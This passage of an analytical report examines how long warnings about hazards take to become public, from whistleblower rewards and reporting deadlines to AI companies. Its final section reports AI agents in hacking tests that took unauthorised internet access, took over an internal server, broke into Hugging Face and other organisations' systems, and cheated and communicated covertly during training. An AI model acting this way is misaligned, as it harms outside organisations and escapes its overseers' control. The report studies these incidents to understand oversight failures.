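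The percentages correspond to only about 20 health-care cases, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain all of it. Dyck and colleagues also checked whether employees speak up more in regulated industries generally, or in companies with fewer layers of management, where staff can see more of what executives do. Neither explained the difference. This is good evidence that some employees in other industries knew of frauds and kept quiet, since money cannot make people report something they haven't noticed, although it could make them look harder.

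Legal protection without a reward had no visible effect. In July 2002, after Enron's collapse, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made it harder for companies to fire employees who report fraud. The share of frauds exposed by employees then fell from 18% to 13%. But the same reforms changed the rules for auditors, whose share rose from 6% to 24%, which would have reduced the employees' share even if just as many employees had come forward. Among the frauds that auditors did not expose, the employees' share was about 19% before the act and 17% after it. With so few cases, this comparison could easily have missed a modest benefit.

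### What larger rewards bring in

Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so a cleaner test would change the reward while keeping the industry the same. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) comes close to that test. It uses three federal appeals court rulings, issued at different times, that made lawsuits under the False Claims Act more lucrative for whistleblowers. Each ruling bound only the lower courts in its own region, so the researchers could compare those courts with the rest of the country. They studied more than 5,000 lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012.

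Whistleblowers filed 6.9% more lawsuits where the rewards had grown. The extra suits do not seem to have been mostly baseless, because the shares that the Justice Department joined and that ended in a settlement both rose by about 3%. Whistleblowers in those regions were also no less likely to have told their employer first. In an earlier version of the study, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019), *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, about half had done so.

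The 6.9% increase is real but small. It came from enlarging an existing reward, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if a government introduced rewards where none existed. The health-care gap is more direct evidence on that question, and it is much larger. In their survey of the research, *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, Spagnolo and Nyreröd call the overall evidence on rewards "rather encouraging".

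Employers' worry about false reports has more support where reporting is easy. A lawsuit takes a lawyer and a lot of time, but anyone can send the SEC a tip. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency received about 27,000 tips that year, and two people sent roughly 12,000 of them.

### What happens to those who speak

Dyck and colleagues identified 17 of the employees who exposed frauds. Fourteen of them (82%) said their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Many said they would not do it again. In 37% or 45% of cases (the paper gives both figures), the employee had hidden their name.

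In Dey and colleagues' larger sample, whistleblowers reported no retaliation in only 21% of cases. Employers fired more than a third of the whistleblowers, harassed about 16%, and opened an internal investigation in just 6% of cases.

These figures come mostly from the whistleblowers themselves, often in lawsuits where claiming retaliation helps their case. The order of events can also be unclear. Some of the 17 had sued for wrongful dismissal, and Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether the company fired them for complaining or they complained because it fired them. Both samples also include only people who chose to speak. Employees who expected worse treatment presumably stayed silent, so the data leave out the treatment they feared.

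Dey and colleagues used public records to compare up to 1,168 whistleblowers with coworkers of similar age and position. The whistleblowers' income was 7% to 9% lower, or about $5,500 to $6,500 a year, and was still lower ten years after the lawsuit. The researchers found no meaningful difference in divorces or trouble with the law. They estimate the expected reward at about $140,000.

On average the reward covers the loss, even after a long wait. The lawsuits in Dyck and colleagues' sample took five to ten years to pay out. At a discount rate of 10%, $140,000 received in ten years is worth about $54,000 today, while losing $6,500 a year for ten years costs about $40,000. But only 30% of the lawsuits ended in a settlement, according to the 2019 version, so most whistleblowers probably received nothing. An employee with a mortgage may reasonably decline to take that risk.

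### Whether the reports come earlier

Employees exposed frauds after a median of 17 months, slightly later than the 14 months for all outside detectors and employees together. Employees therefore do not appear to expose fraud faster than other detectors.

The 17-month figure for employees doesn't mean they are slow, because they may expose frauds that nobody outside could have found and that would otherwise have taken much longer to come out. Analysts, who were quickest at nine months, work from published accounts and so catch the frauds that show up there. The figures also run from the start of the fraud. Measuring the effect of a reward requires knowing how long an employee who already knew about the fraud waited before telling anyone, which is hard to establish. Comparing the length of health-care frauds with others would be a useful start.

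To encourage prompt reporting, the SEC can reduce a whistleblower's award for unreasonable delay. It made eight such reductions in fiscal year 2025, so some people evidently wait even when waiting costs them money.

Regulators seem to move faster once an employee has reported. Call, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, matched 934 employee complaints from 2002 to 2010 with actions that the SEC and the Justice Department brought over false accounts. When a whistleblower had come forward, regulators began proceedings sooner, penalties were higher, and executives' prison sentences were longer.

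An earlier version, Call, Martin and colleagues (2015), *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, covered 1,133 enforcement actions from 1978 to 2012, of which 145 involved a whistleblower. In those cases the whole process took about ten months (10.9%) longer, which implies a normal length of more than seven years. Both results can be true, because a whistleblower may help investigators start early and then give them more to investigate.

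Neither version covers complaints that led nowhere, which is a serious gap. Harry Markopolos, an outside analyst, warned the SEC five times, starting in May 2000, that the financier Bernard Madoff was running a fraud. The agency failed to stop Madoff for most of a decade. Such a warning would count as a very early report in a study of reporting, but would not appear in a study of cases that regulators pursued because of a tip. The 934 complaints also came only from employees who said their employer had punished them for reporting, so they leave out people who reported without being punished.

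### Hotlines inside the company

Most employees who see a problem can report it internally before going to a regulator. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act required listed companies to give staff a confidential way to do so. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports to internal hotlines at more than 1,000 American companies. Personnel matters such as harassment made up 54.9% of the reports, workplace safety 8.1% (roughly 160,000 reports), and accounting, the reason for the law, 0.7%.

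Companies with more internal reports went on to face fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. In an early version of the study, described in Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, a company whose staff used the hotline one standard deviation more than average had 3.8% fewer lawsuits pending the next year and paid 9.1% less in settlements. Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, conclude that many reports are a sign of managers who want to deal with problems early, not of a company with more to hide.

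Hotlines themselves may do little to reduce lawsuits. Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines a Clear Return on Investment* quotes the same researchers' finding that companies with weak governance and weak internal controls use their hotlines less. Well-run companies would probably face fewer lawsuits even without a hotline. Still, the association between hotline use and fewer lawsuits is hard to reconcile with the fear that anonymous complaints seriously damage a company.

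Managers also worry that a hotline leaves a digital record that a court could later demand. This is an advantage for the public, because a lawsuit could reveal the report.

Some evidence suggests that outside rewards draw reports away from internal hotlines. After Congress created the SEC's reward programme in 2010, accounting complaints became a smaller share of internal reports. But other complaints may have grown faster, and Dey and colleagues found no such shift among people who sued.

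A hotline can get warnings to senior managers sooner, but it doesn't directly affect when the public finds out. That delay may not matter much if managers fix the fault. But Facebook's executives and Boeing's managers already had the warnings, so giving employees another way to reach them would have made little difference.

### Reports that stay confidential

Paying for reports can even delay publication. A lawsuit under the False Claims Act starts under seal, so that the Justice Department can investigate without alerting the company. Dey and colleagues found that these investigations took 36.5% longer where rewards had grown, which would add about nine months to a two-year investigation. They read this as a sign that the new information was better and deserved more work. Meanwhile, the public, including anyone the fraud was hurting, did not know about the accusation. But larger rewards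 delay publication only in cases that would have come out anyway, and some of these lawsuits would not have been filed without them.

The SEC's programme also runs on private tips. It pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money collected when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026), written for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, reports that the agency made 65 awards worth more than $158 million in the year to September 2026. The year before, it paid $60 million to 48 people. But Smoak thinks the agency has become less generous than it was in its years of very large awards.

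Few tips lead to anything the public can see. The SEC filed 348 enforcement actions in fiscal year 2026 (SEC, 2026). The year before, it received about 15,000 tips, excluding 12,000 sent by two people. That is more than 40 tips for every action. Many tips are surely worthless, and many actions don't start with a tip, but the public learns nothing from a tip that the agency reads and sets aside.

The SEC's whistleblower programme pays nothing for telling the public directly. In a case reported in Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award*, a man told a journalist about possible foreign bribery but gave the SEC the same information only when its investigation was well under way. The court held that he was not entitled to an award. The rule makes sense for an agency that wants evidence before suspects can destroy it, but it means the programme pays people to use the route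 that keeps the public waiting. Frances Haugen went to both the SEC and a newspaper, and the newspaper ended the delay.

Rewards may prevent some fraud, a benefit that measures of delay would not detect. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes research by an economist named Lee, who found that reward laws made accounting fraud about 7% less likely. But fear of informers can also lead managers to write less down, as DuPont's managers did.

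### From fraud to safety

Reward programmes pay whistleblowers a share of the money collected when a company has broken the law, but safety warnings often involve neither a violation nor any money to collect. An engineer who told the FAA about Boeing's simulator result in 2012 would have had no violation to report. When Briggs Morrison wrote about blood clots in 1997, Merck had not yet sold any Vioxx. American law also offers rewards for reporting dangerous defects in cars, but these too are a share of the penalties.

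Tying rewards to penalties can discourage early safety warnings. A false claim on the government is complete as soon as the company submits it, so an employee can report it at once and still earn a reward. A safety warning is most valuable before anyone gets hurt, but if the company heeds it and repairs the fault, there may be no penalty and therefore no reward for the employee.

Employees are also less certain about danger than about fraud. Someone who sees a colleague invent an invoice knows it is false, whereas Boisjoly could not prove that the O-rings would fail. A reward paid only if a case succeeds gives such employees little reason to report a risk they put at one in twenty, even if that risk would justify grounding an aircraft. Legal protection suits these warnings better, provided it covers employees who were honestly wrong and those who report dangers that are not illegal.

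One of the 216 cases did begin with safety complaints. In 1997 and 1998, maintenance workers at America West Airlines made an unusually large number of complaints to the FAA's safety hotline about the quality of outside contractors' work. The workers were negotiating with the airline over its use of those contractors, so they had their own reasons to complain, but no reward was available. According to Dyck and colleagues' case summaries, the airline had described the extra inspections it was receiving as routine. The FAA then put it on a safety watch list, which newspapers reported in June 1998, and later fined it $5 million.

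## Whether reporting deadlines shorten the delay

Whistleblower rewards leave one employee to decide whether and when to speak, whereas a reporting deadline requires the organisation to report by a set date. In Marinovic and Varas's model, managers hide damage for as long as the share price makes it worthwhile, but a manager who misses a fixed deadline breaks the law. Cautious staff can also cite the deadline instead of accusing a colleague of hiding something.

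A reporting deadline can shorten only the time after its trigger, the event or judgement from which the deadline is counted. If a company takes nine years to reach the trigger and then five days to report, a one-day deadline would cut only four days from the delay.

### What starts the clock

The triggers in five American rules vary widely.

| Subject of the report | Who reports to whom | Deadline | What starts the clock |
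|---|---|---|---|
| Safety defect in a vehicle | Carmaker to the road safety regulator | Five working days | The carmaker decides that the defect affects safety |
| Serious, unexpected side effect of a drug | Manufacturer to the FDA | 15 calendar days | The manufacturer receives the information |
| Listed event at a nuclear plant | Operator to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | One to eight hours | The event occurs, or the operator declares an emergency |
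| Material cyber incident | Listed company to investors | Four business days | The company decides that the incident is material |
| Imminent danger at a mine | Listed mine owner to investors | Four business days | The owner receives a government inspector's order |

Carmakers influence when their five-day deadline starts, because it runs from the company's own finding that a defect affects safety (Insurance Journal, 2014). Similarly, the four-day deadline for cyber incidents starts when the company judges an incident material, meaning important to investors, according to Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*. The company must make that judgement "without unreasonable delay", but *Cybersecurity Incidents* notes that discovery and filing can still be weeks apart.

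Drug companies have less discretion over when the reporting period starts, because their 15 days run from "the initial receipt of the information" (regulation quoted in Medical Xpress, 2015). Mine owners have even less. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that certain enforcement actions by the mine safety regulator trigger the filing, so the owner doesn't decide when the period starts.

### General Motors and the five-day rule

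On Friday 31 January 2014, a General Motors committee decided to recall cars with the faulty ignition switch. A week later the company told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator. If the deadline of five working days is counted from the committee's decision, GM met it, although its engineers had known about the fault for about a decade.

GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), he told the Senate that the engineers who decided in 2004 and 2005 that the stalling was not a safety issue did not understand that the airbags would fail too. Committees therefore debated whether each possible repair was worth its cost, and no deadline applied because GM had not classified the fault as a safety defect.

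In February 2005 GM sent its dealers a notice about the stalling. According to Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014), GM told dealers to advise customers to take unessential items off their key chains. GM did not send the notice to customers.

In 2006 the GM engineer who had approved the weak switch authorised a stronger one but kept the same part number, and he later told investigators that he had never changed the switch. The investigators could not understand why newer cars with what appeared to be the same switch had such a different accident record. People outside GM, including a Wisconsin state trooper, linked the switch to the airbag failures as early as 2007. By 2011, GM's outside lawyers were warning that the company might have to pay punitive damages for failing to act.

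The proof came in 2013, when an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took apart switches from different years and found that they differed. *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (MPR News, 2014) reports that the recall took another ten months, partly because nobody immediately told the recall committee about the fatal accidents. On 19 December, six weeks before the committee's decision, a GM contract employee asked the supplier for at least 500,000 replacement switches "ASAP", Insurance Journal reported.

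If a reporting deadline runs from a company's own decision, a company that never makes that decision cannot miss the deadline. Valukas found no evidence of a deliberate cover-up at GM. But he wrote that the switch had passed through "an astonishing number of committees" and that he could not establish who had made the decisions, according to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014). Employees told him about a "GM salute", which The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released* describes as crossing one's arms and pointing at other people.

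The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, rejected Valukas's account. In *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas re* (2014), it accused him of omitting material showing that GM's top management did consider stalling on a safety defect. GM was paying for his investigation. How much blame the managers deserve depends on who is right, but the five-day rule failed either way because it let the company that would pay for the recall decide whether there was anything to report.

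On 26 February 2014, the regulator opened an investigation into the timing of GM's decision, according to a consent order (NHTSA, 2014). That May, GM agreed to a civil penalty of $35 million, then the legal maximum, or about $16 for each of the 2.19 million cars it recalled in the United States. In 2015, it forfeited $900 million, or about $410 a car, to settle the criminal case over the concealment. By then, its compensation fund had accepted claims for 124 deaths. GM also dismissed 15 employees.

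### Late reports of drug side effects

The 15-day rule for medicines has a firmer trigger, and companies mostly comply. *Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) examined 1.6 million reports that manufacturers sent to the FDA between January 2004 and June 2014. About 10%, or 160,383, were late, and 40,500 of the late reports involved deaths, according to BioPharma Dive. Companies were more likely to be late when a patient had died, according to *Research reveals drug manufacturers delay reporting patient harm to FDA* in Becker's Hospital Review.

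Companies may spend longer checking reports of deaths, but the rule gives them no extra time. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events*, the researchers say they have probably underestimated the problem, because the FDA has accused some manufacturers of classifying serious events as less serious. This misclassification could also explain part of the difference between deaths and other events. A company can avoid the deadline by calling a hospital stay minor, but it can hardly call a death minor, so a slow report of a death is more likely to be recorded as late.

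Nine in ten reports arrived on time even though, according to the editor of the journal that published the study, the FDA had never disciplined a company for missing the deadline. The consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills points out that the agency can withdraw approval from a drug whose maker fails to report. But that would also take the drug away from patients who need it, so companies have little reason to fear it. A fine would probably deter them more if the agency actually imposed it.

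The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show how quickly companies would have reported without the rule. Prompt reporting also does not settle how a report should be interpreted. Reporting heart attacks within fifteen days could not have resolved the dispute over Vioxx, because no single case showed whether the drug was the cause.

### Software flaws and a clock outside the company

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, sets deadlines that are not backed by law. It tells the software's maker about a flaw and publishes the details after about 90 days, even if the maker has not repaired it. Google's researchers had earlier let makers choose the publication date. Over more than a decade of that approach, many repairs took longer than six months and some flaws were never repaired, according to a guide by Project Zero (2019), last updated in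 2025.

By July 2025 the team had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws and had published 95 of them without a repair. It describes this as 95.5% fixed under deadline, but that figure counts repairs made during a 14-day grace period as on time. Since the grace period began in February 2015, makers had repaired 1,629 of 1,927 flaws (84.5%) within 90 days and another 238 in the next two weeks. Those 238 were about four-fifths of the flaws that missed the 90-day deadline, which suggests that companies were working towards the date.

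The share of flaws fixed on time has not risen much. Google (2015) put it at 85% for the early flaws, but counted only those already repaired. Project Zero's public list, *Reporting Transparency*, shows that by 3 November 2026 the deadline had passed for 46 of the flaws the team had reported that year. Makers had fixed 37 of them (80%) on time and three after 94 to 101 days, while six were still open. Five of those six were in Google's own Pixel phones and Android software.

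The comparison with the years before deadlines rests on Google's own account. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) provides better evidence that publicity speeds up repairs. In that study, software makers were almost two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment once a flaw was public. For example, raising the chance of a repair from 1% to 2.5% a day would cut the time it takes to repair half of all flaws from 69 days to about 27. The flaws that became public early were not chosen at random, so some of the difference may reflect the kinds of flaws they were.

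An analysis of 473 flaws that attackers had exploited, however, found that publishing working attack code before a repair exists gives criminals a head start and does not make companies hurry, according to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*. But deadlines mostly work by getting companies to repair flaws before anyone publishes them. Project Zero rarely has to carry out its threat to publish, and a study of exploited flaws leaves out those that companies quietly repaired to meet a deadline.

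In November 2026 Project Zero made its deadline stricter. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team would publish flaws 90 days after reporting them, with few exceptions, and would stop negotiating over whether a repair was complete. The period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. The team says it made the change because AI has made it much easier for attackers to find the same flaws before the makers fix them.

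Three days later the AI company Anthropic, which uses its own models to search for flaws, shortened its deadline too. From January 2027 it will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, instead of 90. But *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also acknowledges that some serious flaws had passed the existing 90-day deadline and were still unpublished. Anthropic gave the makers of the affected products another 30 days. Having an outsider set the deadline is therefore not enough if the outsider can let it slip.

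### Mine safety records that were already public

Safety information may go unread even after it is published. American mine operators already had to report injuries to the Mine Safety and Health Administration, which posts safety records on its website. The Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law of 2010, required publicly traded mine owners to also include those records in their reports to investors, and to make the separate four-day filing whenever an inspector issued an imminent danger order.

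Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, used this duplication to separate the effect of information being noticed from the effect of its being available. They compared mines whose owners were subject to the new rule with mines whose owners were not. According to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, the sample included 151 owners that had to file. Mines subject to the rule had about 11% fewer safety citations per hour of inspection and 13% fewer injuries, relative to the other mines. Productivity fell by 0.9%.

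Investors reacted to citations in company filings even though they could have found them on the regulator's website. The typical share price reaction was 1.4 percentage points worse when a citation appeared in both places than when it appeared only on the website, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*. Mutual funds' ownership of a company also fell more than twice as much after an imminent danger order if the order appeared in a filing too.

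Citations, which government inspectors issue, fell by about as much as injuries did, so the improvement is unlikely to be just owners recording fewer accidents. It is harder to separate the law's effect from that of the disaster that preceded it, an explosion in April 2010 that killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch, a West Virginia mine with a listed owner. Other listed companies may have improved safety partly in response to the explosion, though the investors' reactions make it unlikely that this explains the whole effect.

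Making a document public does not end the hazard delay if nobody reads it. The trooper's finding about GM's airbags had little effect for years because it did not reach the people who could have acted on it.

### Which features matter

The most important feature of a reporting deadline is probably an objective trigger. GM took about nine years to reach a trigger that depended on its own judgement, while drug companies sent 90% of their reports within 15 days of a trigger that mostly didn't depend on theirs. The comparison is rough, because reporting a side effect costs far less than recalling two million cars. But outsiders can check the date of a death, a lawsuit or an inspector's order more easily than the date a committee reached a decision. AI incident-reporting laws also depend on which kind of trigger they use.

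Where a rule has to rely on the company's judgement, it can still limit how long the company takes to decide. The American consumer-product rules allow ten days for an investigation. A ten-day limit would have forced GM to classify the stalling in 2005. The engineers might still have classified it wrongly, but the regulator would have had a dated decision to challenge.

Someone outside the company should also keep track of the deadline. NHTSA had the power to investigate GM's timing but did so only after the recall, when people had already been harmed by the delay. Project Zero knows when each deadline began because it sent the report itself. Few outsiders know this for a car or a medicine, because the manufacturer has most of the evidence.

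Penalties must be large enough to change managers' decisions and likely enough that managers expect them. GM's $35 million penalty was too small for a company of its size, and its $900 million penalty came too late for the managers who had delayed the repair to undo the harm. For software makers, the penalty is publication of the flaw, which happens on a known date without a trial.

Automatic publication also prevents a warning from stopping at the regulator. A deadline for telling the FAA about the 737 MAX's inoperative alert would have shortened Boeing's part of the delay but not the FAA's.

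### What deadlines can cost

A strict rule can produce more reports than people can handle. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, many of whom are volunteers, and knew of repairs to only 629 (12%). Some of the reports were recent, but Anthropic says the bottleneck is the human capacity to check, report and repair flaws. Luta Security, a consultancy whose founder helped write an international standard on handling flaws, argues that people must still test AI-supplied repairs to make sure they don't break something else. In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic therefore promises to try to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports.

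Companies make a similar complaint about reports to investors. Paul Atkins, the chairman of the SEC, wants to replace strict disclosure rules that he says often yield irrelevant information, according to Thomson Reuters. One criticism, published on the legal site Mondaq, is that mine owners must disclose citations even if the regulator later reduces or withdraws them, which happens to a substantial share. These errors harm the owners, but waiting for every appeal would bring back the delay the rule was meant to remove, and injuries fell despite the errors.

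Deadlines also encourage companies to describe dangers in ways that avoid triggering the deadline. In a 2008 training presentation, GM told employees to avoid words such as "defect" and "safety" in their reports. Starting the deadline from an event rather than a judgement reduces this problem but does not remove it, since drug companies still decide which side effects count as serious.

Publishing a flaw before a repair exists can put people at risk. Project Zero used to argue that one published flaw rarely helps attackers much, because they need considerable skill and usually several flaws to build an attack. Silvanovich now writes that AI has greatly shortened the time attackers need, which makes an unrepaired flaw more dangerous both to publish and to keep secret. Makers told the team that cutting the deadline immediately would expose users while makers were still improving their repair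 processes, and that some companies might stop trying to meet a date they considered impossible. The team is therefore shortening the deadline in stages.

This objection is much weaker for most physical products, because nobody can use a warning about an ignition switch to attack the drivers. GM had no repair to offer in February 2005, but its notice to dealers already advised taking extra keys off the key chain. Drivers could have done this nine years before the recall.

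## Delays recorded so far at AI developers

AI companies are too young to have hidden a danger for as long as General Motors did. But several of their internal warnings, most of them at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, now have dates reliable enough to measure how long they took to become public.

### Equity in exchange for silence

The earliest disclosure concerned a contract that discouraged warnings. On 17 May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI made departing employees agree never to criticise the company. According to a passage quoted by the programmer Willison (2024), they could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose the equity they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

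In a leaked letter, OpenAI (2024) gave departing staff 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their equity. The release required them to keep its terms secret and not to make disparaging statements intended to harm the company's reputation. If they broke either promise, OpenAI could go to arbitration to take the equity back. They could still give information to government agencies, but no American agency licensed AI models. A former employee who signed therefore could not take a warning to a newspaper, only to an official who probably had no power to act on it.

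Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed the problem only about a month earlier, according to a Vox report quoted by Hasnain. But Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that Kwon and the chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed some of the documents containing the threat. Kwon signed as general counsel, the company's top lawyer, which makes a five-year oversight harder to believe, although executives do sign papers they have not read closely.

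On 23 May, six days after the Vox report, OpenAI told former employees that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. It also released them from the ban on criticism unless the ban was mutual, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The provision had been in place for about five years before it became public.

Those five years make every other measurement of OpenAI's early years less certain, because nobody can tell how many former employees had something to report but kept quiet to protect their equity. They are not a hazard delay themselves, because the contract was not a danger to the public.

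### The Right to Warn letter

Twelve days after OpenAI dropped the clause, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI. The four who still worked there all signed anonymously, so they evidently still feared retaliation.

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, but many AI risks are not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop punishing criticism about risks and to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Employees would use that channel first, but could go public with confidential information if it failed.

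The letter is not an internal warning in the sense used here because it describes no particular incident or test result. The signatories also noted that AI companies had already acknowledged the general risks, including human extinction. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was sceptical because the group offered so little concrete evidence. That is a fair criticism, but confidentiality agreements would make the signatories equally vague whether or not they knew something alarming.

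### A breach that staff heard about first

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details of its technology. Executives told employees at a company-wide meeting that April. The public learned of the breach about 15 months later, when The New York Times reported it based on accounts from two people who knew of the incident. These details come from *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), The Star's reprint of the Times article.

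The executives had decided against a public announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Nobody outside the company could check this judgement, and the executives had an interest in the answer. Still, according to the article, there was little evidence at the time that AI technology was a significant risk to national security, so the executives may have sincerely thought the theft unimportant.

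After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI manager working on the safety of future systems, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to keep the Chinese government and others from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. He said the company cited a leak of other information but that its real motive was political. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his departure.

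### Testers who felt something was off

OpenAI's shortest delay involves a much weaker warning. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. It began to withdraw the update three days later. On 2 May, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained what had gone wrong and admitted that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour "slightly off" before the launch (quoted by Willison).

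The public therefore learned of the testers' doubts a week after the release. The testers had only a vague feeling that the model was off and had not identified a specific danger. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust those results over the testers. As in the Challenger teleconference, the people with doubts had no numbers to support them.

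### Hugging Face: who knew what, and when

The Hugging Face break-in has the most detailed timeline of any AI case because OpenAI reconstructed it day by day in a technical report. The table measures the delay from about 26 May 2026, when an internal team saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 26 May |
|---|---|---|
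| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI notices the agents' behaviour | 0 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the test can continue | 32 |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal server | 40 |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | 42 |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 46 to 48 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 51 |
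| 21 July | OpenAI says its agents were responsible | 56 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes the early signs | 92 |

The hazard delay was 56 days counting from the team's observation, or 24 days counting from the June alert. The knowledge delay was 92 or 60 days, counting from the same two dates. OpenAI executives had described the agents' messages at a security conference in Las Vegas in early August (Fortune, 2026), but the public learned only from the August report that staff had noticed the messages when the agents sent them.

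Neither starting point fully meets the definition of an internal warning. OpenAI's report summarises the team's observation and the on-call decision in a few sentences, so it is unclear whether anyone wrote in May or June that the agents might cause serious harm.

The most damaging delay was inside OpenAI. Agents attacked Hugging Face on 11 July, more than six weeks after the team's observation and two weeks after the on-call decision. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. They had the server repaired, and the tests resumed two days later. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

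This looks like the structural secrecy that Vaughan described at NASA. The alerts may also have looked harmless because OpenAI had asked the agents in this test to find and exploit security flaws. Staff therefore expected signs of hacking, much as NASA's engineers had come to expect burned O-rings.

OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on 20 July, told Hugging Face the same day, and told the public a day later. That was much faster than in the older cases, but OpenAI had little choice about at least part of the disclosure. Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation and would probably have identified the source before long.

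OpenAI had more freedom over whether to disclose the early signs, but it published them anyway and admitted that some "could have triggered an earlier response". By then it was under outside pressure. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company that week, and other states had asked it to preserve its documents, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026).

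### The e-mails to executives

A clearer warning became public a month later. Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees had e-mailed top executives, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response. The New York Times saw the employees' messages and reported on them on 29 September, in an article that Business Standard reprinted as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

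The article gives no exact date for the e-mails. If "months" means at least two months before the break-in, the employees sent them by about 11 May. In that case, the e-mails came before the team's observation and stayed private for more than four and a half months.

Like Boisjoly's memo, the e-mails reached people with the authority to act, so failed escalation cannot explain what followed. The executives' reply is closer to calculation, because they weighed the concern against a release date. But nothing in the article shows that they expected the agents to attack another company and chose to hide it. As the paper describes them, the e-mails warned of weak monitoring, which is less specific than Boisjoly's prediction of a failed joint and a lost crew. Vaughan's "culture of production", with its tight schedules, probably describes the exchange better than concealment does.

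Hindsight makes these two e-mails look more striking, as it does with the older memos. Nobody can tell how much the e-mails stood out without seeing the other messages that executives received that spring.

### Incidents that the company had not noticed

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began to search its own records. The company examined more than 141,000 test runs, according to Fortune (2026), and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic reported that the earliest dated from April. In one incident, a model uploaded malicious software that ran on 15 systems before it was removed, according to Android Authority. Anthropic published the findings on 30 July.

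The delay from discovery to publication was seven days. The delay from the first incident to publication was between 13 and 17 weeks, depending on when in April the incident occurred. None of the five explanations accounts for the longer delay, because nobody had examined the records containing the evidence for this purpose, so there was no warning to suppress, misread or fail to pass on.

Older organisations also failed to analyse data they held, such as NASA's temperature data, but AI companies have more of it. One person would need almost six working years to read 141,000 test records at five minutes each. Yet Anthropic found and published the incidents within a week of starting to look, so it could presumably have found the first one months earlier. American consumer-product rules treat a firm as knowing whatever reasonable care would have revealed, so under those rules the delay might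 well be counted from April.

While investigating the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched the reasoning its models had written during training. It found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication between agents had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the attack. Some of this evidence existed before the attack, but OpenAI measured the trend only afterwards.

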